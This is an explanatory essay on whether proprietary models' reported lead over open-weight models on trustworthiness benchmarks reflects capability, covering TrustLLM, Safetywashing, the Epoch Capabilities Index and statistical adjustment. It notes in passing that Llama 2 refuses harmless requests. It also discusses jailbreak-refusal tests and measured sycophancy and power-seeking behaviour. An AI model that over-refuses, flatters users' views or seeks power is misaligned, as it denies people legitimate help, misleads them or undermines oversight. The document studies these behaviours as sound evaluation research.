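# Controlling for general capability when comparing the trustworthiness of open-weight and proprietary language models

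## The reported gap between open-weight and proprietary models

The developer of an open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama 2, publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can use a proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, only through a product or a programming interface. Researchers who compare the two groups on honesty, safety, fairness and similar properties have often found the proprietary models ahead. But the open-weight models in those comparisons were often smaller and less capable, so it is hard to tell why the proprietary models did better.

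The cause of proprietary models' reported lead in trustworthiness matters to anyone choosing or regulating models. If the cause is capability, the lead should shrink as open-weight models improve, but if it is something that goes with open release itself, more capable open-weight models will not remove it.

### What a trustworthiness benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A trustworthiness benchmark scores several properties, called trustworthiness dimensions. The best-known early example, *TrustLLM* (2024), drew eight dimensions from a literature review. It scored six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness (steady performance when conditions change), privacy and machine ethics. It left out transparency and accountability as too difficult to benchmark. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025)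 kept the same six dimensions in its tests of language models.

Other teams divide trustworthiness differently. DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark focused on OpenAI's GPT models, has eight perspectives, three of which are kinds of robustness. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) has seven dimensions, including "legality" and "data protection". A model's overall ranking therefore depends partly on which list the tester uses.

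Each dimension is divided into tasks. Under safety, for example, the TrustLLM researchers sent every model 1,300 jailbreak prompts, 100 for each of 13 tricks meant to get a model to answer a harmful request instead of refusing it. Under fairness, they asked models whether a sentence expresses a stereotype, opposes one or has nothing to do with one. They scored questions with a right answer by accuracy, and used a small trained classifier to count refusals where refusing was the right response. ChatGPT or GPT-4 graded some open-ended answers, so two of the models under test also served as judges.

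The researchers ranked the models separately on each task and listed the top eight on a "ranking card". These ranks don't show how far apart the scores were. On the jailbreak task, for example, Baidu's proprietary ERNIE came third and the smallest Llama 2 fourth, with refusal rates of 94.9% and 94.5%, a difference of about five prompts in 1,300. Some projects also put both kinds of model on one public list. Hugging Face's *An Introduction to AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard*, for example, announced a leaderboard for open and closed models that used DecodingTrust as the test.

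### TrustLLM's findings and its choice of models

TrustLLM tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, lists each model's size and access status.

| Size, in billions of parameters | Models |
|---|---|
| Undisclosed (all four proprietary) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo ("ChatGPT"), ERNIE-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2 |
| 6 to 7 | ChatGLM2, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b, Vicuna-7b |
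| 12 to 13 | Oasst-12b, Baichuan-13b, Koala-13b, Llama2-13b, Vicuna-13b, Wizardlm-13b |
| 33 | Vicuna-33b |
| 70 | Llama2-70b |

Ten of the twelve open-weight models have 13 billion parameters or fewer. The paper cites a press estimate of around one trillion parameters for GPT-4. If that estimate is roughly right, GPT-4 was more than seventy times the size of the typical open-weight model in the comparison.

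The study had two general findings. First, trustworthiness rises with utility, the paper's term for how well a model reasons, summarises and writes. Huang, Sun and colleagues renamed this "capability" in *Position* (2024), the conference version of the study, and observed that trustworthiness rankings often mirror the models' places on leaderboards of general ability such as MT-Bench. Second, proprietary models generally outperform most open-weight ones on trustworthiness. The researchers called this a serious concern because anyone can download an open-weight model and build it into an application.

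The link with capability could produce the proprietary lead all by itself. Call the difference between the average proprietary score and the average open-weight score, with nothing held constant, the raw gap. Suppose a trustworthiness score rises by *b* points for each point of general capability, at the same rate in both groups, and suppose proprietary models score *d* points higher than open-weight models of equal capability. Then:

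raw gap = *b* × (average proprietary capability − average open-weight capability) + *d*

If *b* is positive and the proprietary group is more capable, the raw gap is positive even when *d* is zero. TrustLLM's general comparison of the two groups concerns the raw gap on the left-hand side and does not show how much of it comes from each term on the right.

The published per-model scores do allow a rough look. Averaging them by group gives these raw gaps, in percentage points, with Llama2-70b, the largest open-weight model, alongside:

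| Task | Proprietary average (4 models) | Open-weight average (12 models) | Raw gap | Llama2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 65.5 | 27.3 | +38.2 | 25.6 |
| Recognising stereotypes | 58.9 | 43.3 | +15.6 | 61.6 |
| Refusing jailbreak prompts | 81.2 | 73.1 | +8.1 | 97.4 |
| Refusing plainly harmful requests | 80.2 | 73.8 | +6.4 | 95.6 |
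| Correcting a false premise in the question | 55.0 | 56.6 | −1.6 | 79.4 |

The reported gap ranges from 38 points in favour of proprietary models to roughly zero. The largest gaps in the table are on the tasks that most resemble ordinary tests of knowledge and comprehension.

Llama 2 and Vicuna each come in three sizes, all open-weight, so access cannot explain the differences in scores within either family. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 scores 10.5% at 7 billion parameters, 18.5% at 13 billion and 25.6% at 70 billion. Vicuna scores 7.7% at 7 billion, 15.3% at 13 billion and 41.2% at 33 billion. Stereotype recognition also improves between the smallest and largest model in each family, from 40.5% to 61.6% in Llama 2 and from 40.9% to 50.5% in Vicuna.

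On jailbreak refusal, by contrast, the models differ mostly by family. All three Llama 2 models refuse between 94% and 98% of the prompts, while the Vicuna models refuse 59.6%, 78.1% and 58.5% in order of size, which shows no trend. *TrustLLM* also notes no clear correlation between size and safety. Two families of three models provide little evidence, and size is only a proxy for capability (ChatGLM2, the smallest model in the study, scores 55.7% on TruthfulQA, more than double Llama2-70b's score). Still, the contrast gives reason to doubt that a single correction for capability would work for every dimension.

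Capability also affects the scores because a model has to understand a task before it can show trustworthy behaviour on it. According to the TrustLLM website, a model needs strong general ability just to understand the questions on moral judgement and stereotype recognition. Huang and colleagues add that some models could not follow complex instructions or answer in the required format, such as a single option letter, and that this biased the results despite efforts to limit it. Five of the twelve open-weight models score below 20% on TruthfulQA, although random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%. Those five may have been unusually untruthful, but trouble with the format seems at least as likely.

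### The exceptions

Llama 2's results are hard to explain if open release is to blame for the gap. Its three models ranked first, second and fourth on jailbreak refusal, and took the top three places on refusing plainly harmful requests, ahead of GPT-4. Llama2-13b agreed with only 0.5% of stereotyped statements, the lowest rate of all 16 models, compared with 1.8% for GPT-4 and ERNIE. The researchers were surprised to find Llama 2 ahead of proprietary models on many tasks, and took it as proof that an open-weight model can do well without an external moderation filter. Llama 2 did well on safety partly because it readily refuses requests, even harmless ones, as a later section discusses.

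Google's PaLM 2 was also an exception among the proprietary models. It refused 48.6% of the jailbreak prompts, a lower rate than every open-weight model except Baichuan-13b. The study included only four proprietary models, so a single model can change their average considerably. Excluding PaLM 2 widens the raw gap in jailbreak refusal from 8 points to 19, while excluding the three Llama 2 models instead widens it to 16. Because removing one model more than doubles the gap, its size reflects the choice of models more than a general difference between open-weight and proprietary models.

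*From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* compared Gemini Pro, Google's next model, with GPT-4 and two open-weight models, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, using test prompts that experts wrote by hand. Gemini Pro did clearly worse than GPT-4 and also worse than some mainstream open models, so this comparison does not settle the matter either. The test is small, with two models on each side, but it has an advantage over TrustLLM's averages because it excludes the many 7- and 13-billion-parameter models that lowered the open-weight results.

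### Recent comparisons disagree

All of those models are now outdated. More recent comparisons include stronger open-weight models and report inconsistent raw gaps.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used *DeepSight*, a safety-testing toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, to compare five proprietary models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash) with nine open-weight ones on text. The open-weight models ranged in size from InternLM3, with 8 billion parameters, up to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The average safety rate was 72.6% for the proprietary models and 71.6% for the open-weight ones. This one-point gap is very small compared with the 17 points between the best and worst performers on the same tests.

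Their performance tiers also mix open-weight and proprietary models. On text, the top tier includes the open-weight Qwen3 and the proprietary Claude, while the bottom tier includes the open-weight Kimi and Google's proprietary Gemini Flash.

The gap was wider on tests that included images, where proprietary models averaged 60.0% and open-weight models 54.5%, and the proprietary models led in all six safety categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that making a model safe across text and images takes more data, testing and engineering than open developers can easily muster. That may be right, though they did not test it. Some of the wider gap could also come from the choice of open-weight models. The same five proprietary models were tested with and without images, but Gemma-3-27B was the only open-weight model included in both sets of tests. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking were left out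 of the multimodal tests, and the models added ranged from the very large InternVL3.5-241B to Ministral-3-14B and the small Kimi-VL. The spread among models was also wider, at 33 points, and an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL, shared the top tier with GPT-5.2.

Zhang and colleagues also report that safety on text correlates positively with the models' cognitive ability. However, their tiers sort models by safety score, not by a separate measure of capability. The correlation does not look strong, since a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is in the top tier and DeepSeek-R1 is in the third.

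*The Safety Divide*, a less technical comparison, points the other way. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. The prompts asked for such things as Holocaust-denial arguments, instructions for explosives, and the addresses of synagogues together with nearby gun shops. A "guardrail score" out of 100 combined how often a model refused, how often it got round its own rules by hedging, and how often it produced harmful content. Among the open-weight models in the main results, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, with 57. (OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 99 by refusing nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of its results.) ADL also tested two proprietary OpenAI models for comparison, one of which, GPT-4o, scored 94.

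ADL notes in its own introduction that open models are typically smaller and less powerful than closed ones. This difference confounds the comparison, and it shows in the results. The lowest refusal rate belonged to a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of its answers was partly nonsense. A Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion parameters went off topic. Models this small would not normally be compared with GPT-4o.

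The other proprietary model in the test, GPT-5, scored 75, nine points below Phi-4 and well below its predecessor. ADL attributes this partly to a design that favours partial, high-level answers over flat refusals. The direction of the gap therefore depends on which of the two OpenAI models represents proprietary models. ADL calls the work exploratory and acknowledges that it used an unrepresentative sample, a narrow set of prompts and keyword-based harm detection, and that it did not report settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

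### Confounding, and what a fair comparison would have to answer

Suppose two running clubs compare their average times over ten kilometres, and the northern club is four minutes faster. Its members are also fifteen years younger on average. Because age affects running times, the four-minute gap combines the effect of age with any effect of the northern club's training. This is called confounding, which happens when a third quantity differs between two groups and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference between the groups themselves. Comparing runners of the same age would remove the effect of age.

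In the comparisons above, access corresponds to the club, capability to age, and the trustworthiness score to the time. Other differences could also affect the scores. Huang and colleagues warn that their English-only tests may have misjudged Chinese models, which were in both the open-weight and proprietary groups. Developers also do different amounts of safety training, and a proprietary product may have filters that a downloaded model lacks. But capability is the most obvious possible explanation for the gap, and researchers can measure it.

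These results leave two questions open. The first is whether a gap remains between open-weight and proprietary models of equal capability. None of the studies above reports this remaining gap, called the adjusted gap. The second is which dimensions of trustworthiness vary independently of capability. If jailbreak refusal is largely independent of capability, then matching models on capability will leave the refusal gap about the same, and something else must explain it. Sixteen models, four of them proprietary, are too few to answer either question precisely. A study of medical robots, discussed under regression below, has a larger sample of 72 models.

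## Choosing what to hold constant and measuring it

A hospital choosing between two chatbots should compare their trustworthiness scores without adjusting for capability, because it will use the chosen chatbot as it comes. Adjusted scores would describe hypothetical versions of the chatbots that the hospital can't get. If the proprietary chatbot refuses more harmful requests, the hospital doesn't need to know whether that is because the model is more capable or because its developer worked harder on refusals.

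The gap that remains after adjusting for general capability is better evidence than the raw gap of whether developers of open-weight models do less safety work, because it compares models at the same capability level. A small model may do badly on a safety test despite careful training, so its low score is weak evidence of how hard its developer tried. The adjusted gap is still only indirect evidence of effort, since a filter in a proprietary product can also raise the product's score.

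### When to adjust for capability

Suppose a company trains several models, then publishes the weights of the weaker ones and sells access to the strongest. The models' capability influenced how they were released, so it is a confounder, like age in the running-club example, and a comparison should adjust for it.

Now suppose another company commits in advance to publishing every model it trains. It earns less from its models, so it can afford less computing power and trains weaker ones, which do worse on trustworthiness tests. In this case open release does lower trustworthiness, by lowering capability. Statisticians would call capability a mediator here, because it passes on the effect of open release. Holding a mediator constant removes the part of the effect that runs through it.

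In a hypothetical case, open release lowers a model's capability by 10 points because the developer loses revenue, each capability point adds half a point to the model's trustworthiness score, and open release lowers that score by another 2 points by other routes. The total effect is a loss of 7 points, but the gap after adjusting for capability is only 2. A regulator deciding whether a company may publish one finished model needs the adjusted gap, because that model's capability is already fixed. The total effect is the right figure for a government considering whether to make every developer publish its weights, because the rule would change what developers can afford to train.

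We can't tell from the scores which of the two stories is true, because open-weight models would be weaker and less trustworthy under both. Choosing between them requires knowing how companies decide what to train and release. Each story is probably true of some developers.

Adjusting for capability can also mislead when safety training lowers the capability score. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous chemistry questions might also refuse some harmless ones in a capability test. Suppose again that each point of capability adds half a point of trustworthiness. Developer A starts with a model that scores 50 on capability and gives it safety training, which adds 20 points of trustworthiness but lowers the capability score to 46, only because the model refuses harmless questions. Developer B does no safety training. A researcher who matches models on their final scores will pair A's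 model with a model from B that also scores 46. B's model is actually 4 points less capable, which makes it 2 points less trustworthy. The researcher therefore finds a difference of 22 points and overstates the benefit of safety training by 2. On a dimension of trustworthiness that gets worse as capability rises, the researcher would understate the benefit instead.

One remedy is to measure capability before safety training. Developers of open-weight models often publish a base model, which has only learned to predict text, alongside the chat model they made from it. Developers of proprietary models seldom give outsiders access to a base model, so outside researchers can usually take this measurement only for open-weight models.

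### Parameters, compute, date or a capability score

A researcher who decides to adjust for capability needs a number to represent it. Four common choices are parameter count, training compute, release date and a score built from capability tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score of the last kind that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from several dozen benchmarks, helps show how well the other three track capability. A higher ECI means a more capable model, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

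Parameter count is easy to look up for an open-weight model, but developers of proprietary models rarely disclose it. It is also ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, so a researcher could reasonably match it with a model of either size.

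Models of the same size also become more capable each year. Meta's Llama 2-70B had an ECI of 113.6 in July 2023, and Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters, reached 127.4 in December 2024. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, which Meta released on the same day in July 2024, have ECIs of 115.4 and 129.0. So 17 months of progress at a fixed size added about as much capability as a fiftyfold increase in size. By April 2026, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, had an ECI of 145.0, 16 points above the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

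Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, reflects both the model's size and the amount of training data. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Compute tracks capability closely among open-weight models of the same generation, but it misses improvements in data and method. According to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, compute figures are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

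Release date is public for every model, but its main weakness as a control is that models released together can differ widely in capability. The two Llama 3.1 models share a release date and differ by almost 14 points. Even the best open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary models released at the same time. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The lag is similar on ECI, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months earlier. Matching DeepSeek V4 Pro with a proprietary flagship released in the same month would therefore leave a large capability difference uncontrolled.

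Release date is still worth recording alongside capability. Developers learn new safety methods and attackers learn new attack techniques, so two equally capable models from different years may differ in trustworthiness for reasons unrelated to whether their weights are open.

A capability score is the most direct of the four. It needs no disclosure from the developer, because anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it. However, the researcher must choose the tests and decide how to combine their results.

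### The "Safetywashing" method

The best-known way of using such a score on trustworthiness benchmarks comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. The researchers wanted to know which safety benchmarks a developer could score higher on simply by training a bigger model.

They began with 12 capability tests, including MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They put the results in a benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then standardised each column by subtracting the test's average from every score and dividing the result by the test's standard deviation. This gives every column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a test with widely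 spread scores does not dominate the others.

Next they looked for the weighted sum of the 12 columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This set of weights is the first principal component. Projecting a model onto it means computing its weighted sum:

capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model *i* on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test.

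If two tests have a positive correlation *r*, both get the same weight, about 0.71, and the weighted sum captures (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it captures 90%. With a correlation near zero, it captures barely more than half, which is no better than using one test alone. So a single score is a good summary only if the tests rank the models in largely the same order.

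In *Safetywashing*, scores on different capability tests largely rose and fell together. The capability score, the first principal component of the test results, captured 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. For the chat models, the average correlation between two capability tests was 0.675, which Ren and colleagues write as 67.5%. The two chat-model figures are close to being one finding, because if 12 tests all had correlations of 0.675 with one another, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variance, or 70%.

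The chat models' scores run from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5. Zero is the average of this set of models, so the scores can't be compared with those from another set, including the base models, which Ren and colleagues scored in a separate run. Rankings are still comparable, and they differ between the two runs. Qwen-1.5 110B is second among the base models and seventh among the chat models, while Llama-3 8B rises from thirteenth to tenth. Training after the base stage therefore changes how models rank on capability. The rankings don't show how much of this change comes from safety training, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

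The last step is the capability correlation. Ren and colleagues ran the same models on each safety benchmark and turned the scores round where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model. For attacks, for example, they counted the share that failed. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and the safety score. This uses only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety, and there are *n* models without ties, then:

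ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the two orders were exactly opposite, ρ would be −1, meaning that more capable models do worse on the safety test. Ranks suit this comparison because the relation need not be linear, and test scores often flatten out near 0% or 100%.

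As a check, Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score. They could find or estimate compute for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, compute and the capability score had a rank correlation of 96.5%, so in this sample the two measures are nearly interchangeable.

#### What counts as a high correlation

Ren and colleagues judged the size of correlations by convention rather than with statistical tests. They treated a correlation below 40% as low, and compared high ones with the average correlation of 67.5% between capability tests. They also cited the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university admission exams.

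The 67.5% yardstick is also somewhat lenient about what counts as a capability test. It describes how capability tests correlate with each other, whereas a benchmark's capability correlation is with the combined score, which is less noisy than any single test. Among chat models, the 12 tests have an average correlation of 83% with the combined score, partly because each test is included in it. A similar thirteenth test that was left out of the score should have a correlation of about 81% with it. A safety benchmark at 67.5% is therefore less tied to capability than an ordinary capability test.

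A rank correlation also doesn't show how many trustworthiness points come with each point of capability, which is *b* in the previous section's formula for the raw gap. If a benchmark ranked models in exactly the order of their capability but the best and worst were only two points apart, its capability correlation would be 1, yet capability could not explain a ten-point gap. Ren and colleagues found something similar with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that test for harmful and power-seeking behaviour. Scores changed little across models despite a correlation of about −50%, so the researchers looked at slopes as well as correlations.

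#### No proprietary model in the sample

*Safetywashing* tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, all of them open-weight and listed in its appendix. The chat models come from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Falcon, Yi, Qwen, DeepSeek and DBRX families. Ren and colleagues generally left out closed models because their method needed the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer, which is hard to obtain for a closed model, and because some of the testing software did not support closed models.

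They made one partial exception, for GPT-4o, by dropping two of the 12 tests and recalculating the other models' scores on the remaining ten so that they could give it a capability score. GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open-weight model in the set. They did not calculate a capability correlation for it, because that requires a group of models, and they did not include it in the safety analysis.

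The study therefore measures a relation among open-weight models, not the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. It can show that scores on a truthfulness test correlate with capability, which would make a capability difference a plausible cause of a raw gap on that test. But it can't determine how much of the gap, if any, remains when capability is equal, which is the term *d* in the formula. Using its results to adjust a gap also requires assuming that capability and trustworthiness are related in the same way among proprietary models.

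### Indices that cover both kinds of model

ECI fills part of this gap because it puts open-weight and proprietary models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method. Google DeepMind funded that work and some of its researchers co-authored the paper, but Epoch AI maintains the index independently. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

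Principal component analysis needs a full matrix, or a way of filling its holes. Nobody has run every model on 41 benchmarks, so Epoch borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is:

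expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known results. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they took.

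Epoch AI calculates its capability index only from benchmark results, without using information about who made a model, when, or with how much compute. The index is suitable as a control because it also doesn't use access to the weights as an input. Researchers can add access afterwards, using the column for it in a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

ECI scores support the suspicion that TrustLLM's open-weight models were less capable as a group than its proprietary ones. Among the proprietary models, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113.0. Six of the twelve open-weight models, or close versions of them, also have scores, and these average 103.6. But Llama 2-70B scores 113.6, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

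In ADL's test of guardrails, by contrast, capability explains little of the difference between the best-known models. Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 has an ECI of 131.0 and the versions of GPT-4o have ECIs of about 129, yet GPT-4o scored ten points higher on guardrails. GPT-5's ECI is about 20 points higher than either model's, but it scored lower than both on the guardrail test.

Recent open-weight models come close to the top of the scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, has 157.7, and Claude Opus 5, released eight days after Kimi K3, has 161.6. Open-weight and proprietary models now overlap across a wide range of capability. This overlap was missing when GPT-4o stood alone above the models in *Safetywashing*.

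#### Agreement with other measures

Other ways of ranking models give an order similar to ECI's. On the website *Chatbot Arena*, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, found a correlation of 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962) between Chatbot Arena ratings and ECI across 53 models. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests in which models carry out tasks as agents, produced its own capability scale. Its rank correlation with ECI was 0.84 across 74 models, and about the same for programming and mathematics separately.

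Before calculating anything, researchers have to decide which tests measure capability and which measure trustworthiness, and the same test can be classed either way. Ren and colleagues classed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark, one of the safety tests whose link with capability they were investigating. They also classed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety test, under the heading of human oversight of advanced AI, but Epoch uses a subset of it as a capability test. The two lists should not overlap, because if a researcher puts a test into the capability score and then adjusts a gap on that same test for capability, the adjustment removes part of the gap under study.

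#### Errors that differ between the two groups

An error in the capability score that affects one group more than the other is worse than random error, because it can create or hide an adjusted gap. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, an open-weight model with an ECI of 150 is a little less capable than a proprietary model with the same ECI. On a dimension of trustworthiness that improves with capability, the open-weight model will then score lower even if releasing the weights has no effect, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the difference to open release.

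Capability and trustworthiness scores may also come from different test settings. According to *Frontier Lag*, Epoch uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. A trustworthiness study usually runs a model at one setting, often a cheap one, so the model's ECI may describe a stronger configuration than the one tested for safety. It is safer to measure capability and trustworthiness on the same configuration. Government evaluators have at least begun to assess the two together. CAISI's assessment of the open-weight GLM-5.2 covers overall capability, resistance to attacks on agents, and safeguards.

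A single number also leaves out a model's particular strengths. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variance in the benchmark data, less than in *Safetywashing*. The second component is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it tend to be good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, and the five highest scorers are all versions of Claude. Claude models are proprietary, so open-weight and proprietary models may differ on this component even when their ECI is the same. For a trustworthiness test that depends on a specific skill, such as reading images, it may be better to hold that skill constant than to rely on a general score.

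*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises another objection, that existing capability scores do not sufficiently separate a language model's scale from its capability. The thesis proposes a statistical model that does, and reports that it is better at fitting results from a public leaderboard and predicting new scores. The objection matters if size itself affects trustworthiness, for instance if large models memorise more private data than small ones that reason equally well.

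ECI values also change between editions, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in another. That change is small compared with the uncertainty within a single edition, where the 90% interval for Llama 2-70B runs from 106.0 to 117.5. Anyone who uses the index as a control should record the edition and keep the intervals, because a gap of two or three points between models often doesn't reflect a real difference in capability.

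### How much a capability correlation can show

The tables in *Safetywashing* give correlations to a tenth of a percentage point and no intervals. With 26 models the uncertainty is large. The usual way of estimating it, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly the same everywhere:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

One then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3) and converts the two ends back. For a correlation of 0.30 among 26 models, *z* is 0.31 and the margin is 0.41, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.62. (The formula is slightly too optimistic for rank correlations, but the difference is small here.)

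| Observed correlation | 95% interval with 26 models | 95% interval with 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.62 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 0.675 | 0.39 to 0.84 | 0.55 to 0.77 |

With 26 models, a benchmark exactly at the 40% cutoff could be almost unrelated to capability or as closely related to it as two capability tests are to each other. Sorting benchmarks into "low" and "high" is therefore reliable only for those far from the cutoff. Estimating a correlation of 0.30 to within 0.1 would take about 320 models.

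Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the models were independent. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5 and presumably share much of their training data and safety training. If Alibaba made one unusual decision about refusals, it would affect all eight.

Noise in the benchmark has a different effect, which is to pull every correlation towards zero. Call the reliability of a score the share of its variance between models that reflects real differences and not chance. Then, approximately:

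observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the capability score × reliability of the safety score)

Suppose the true correlation between capability and safety is 0.60, the capability score has a reliability of 0.95, and half of the variance in the safety score is chance. The observed correlation will be about 0.41. With slightly more noise, it would fall below 0.40 and the benchmark would count as distinct from capability, even though it is a noisy measure of something closely tied to capability.

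Noise on this scale is a realistic worry. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and wrote that aggregate scores of this kind contain substantial measurement noise. A trustworthiness test with few prompts, such as ADL's set of ten, is probably noisier. Researchers can check a benchmark's reliability by splitting its prompts into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. If the halves have a correlation of *h*, the reliability of the whole test is about 2*h*/(1 + *h*). When the halves barely correlate, a low correlation with capability is no evidence that the benchmark measures anything separate from capability. The same is true of a test that nearly every model passes, such as MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas on which Ren and colleagues found that most models scored around 100%.

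Capability scores have errors too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated a capability score for each of 782 models to study what AI services cost. The typical standard error was 0.135, but the largest was 3.337. When the analysis allowed for this uncertainty, a coefficient in the price model fell to 61% of its original size in the median case. Noisy capability scores also distort a trustworthiness gap adjusted for capability, as the section on regression explains.

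The choice of models can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks in its own data, and cautions that a wide spread of release dates inflates such figures. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, whereas rankings can differ more between tests if all the models are recent. The chat models in *Safetywashing* range from a Qwen with half a billion parameters to Falcon with 180 billion, a much wider range than any buyer would shortlist. A test's scores may correlate with capability across that range but only weakly among the leading models of 2026.

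Release date can also create a correlation between capability and safety scores that capability itself does not cause. Developers have improved their safety training while also making their models more capable, so safety scores may rise with capability only because newer models have had better safety training. In that case, a more capable model with old safety training would score no better. Testing base models, as Ren and colleagues did, is a partial safeguard. These models have not yet had chat training, so a correlation among them is less likely to come from that training.

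## Which truthfulness, ethics and fairness scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on tests of truthfulness, ethics and fairness had correlations with general capability ranging from 82% to −67%. A group of less capable models could therefore score much lower than a more capable group on one test, about the same on another and higher on a third, even if developers trained both groups equally carefully.

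The table shows the results for the 26 open-weight chat models. A negative correlation means that more capable models behave worse. The intervals come from applying Fisher's formula, given in the previous section, to the published correlations.

| Test | What a model has to do | Capability correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judge everyday moral situations | 82.2% | 64% to 92% |
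| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer to a question that invites a common misconception | 81.2% | 62% to 91% |
| BBQ, disambiguated half | Answer a question about people when the passage contains the answer | 76.8% | 54% to 89% |
| Discrim-Eval | Decide on loans, transplants and the like without favouring a group | 33.2% | −6% to 64% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Show no preference for the more stereotyped of two similar sentences | 28.5% | −12% to 61% |
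| BBQ, ambiguous half | Avoid a stereotyped guess when the passage does not contain the answer | −37.3% | −66% to 2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Play text adventures without doing harm or seeking power | −49.9% | −74% to −14% |
| Sycophancy | Answer without repeating the user's preferred view | −66.8% | −84% to −38% |

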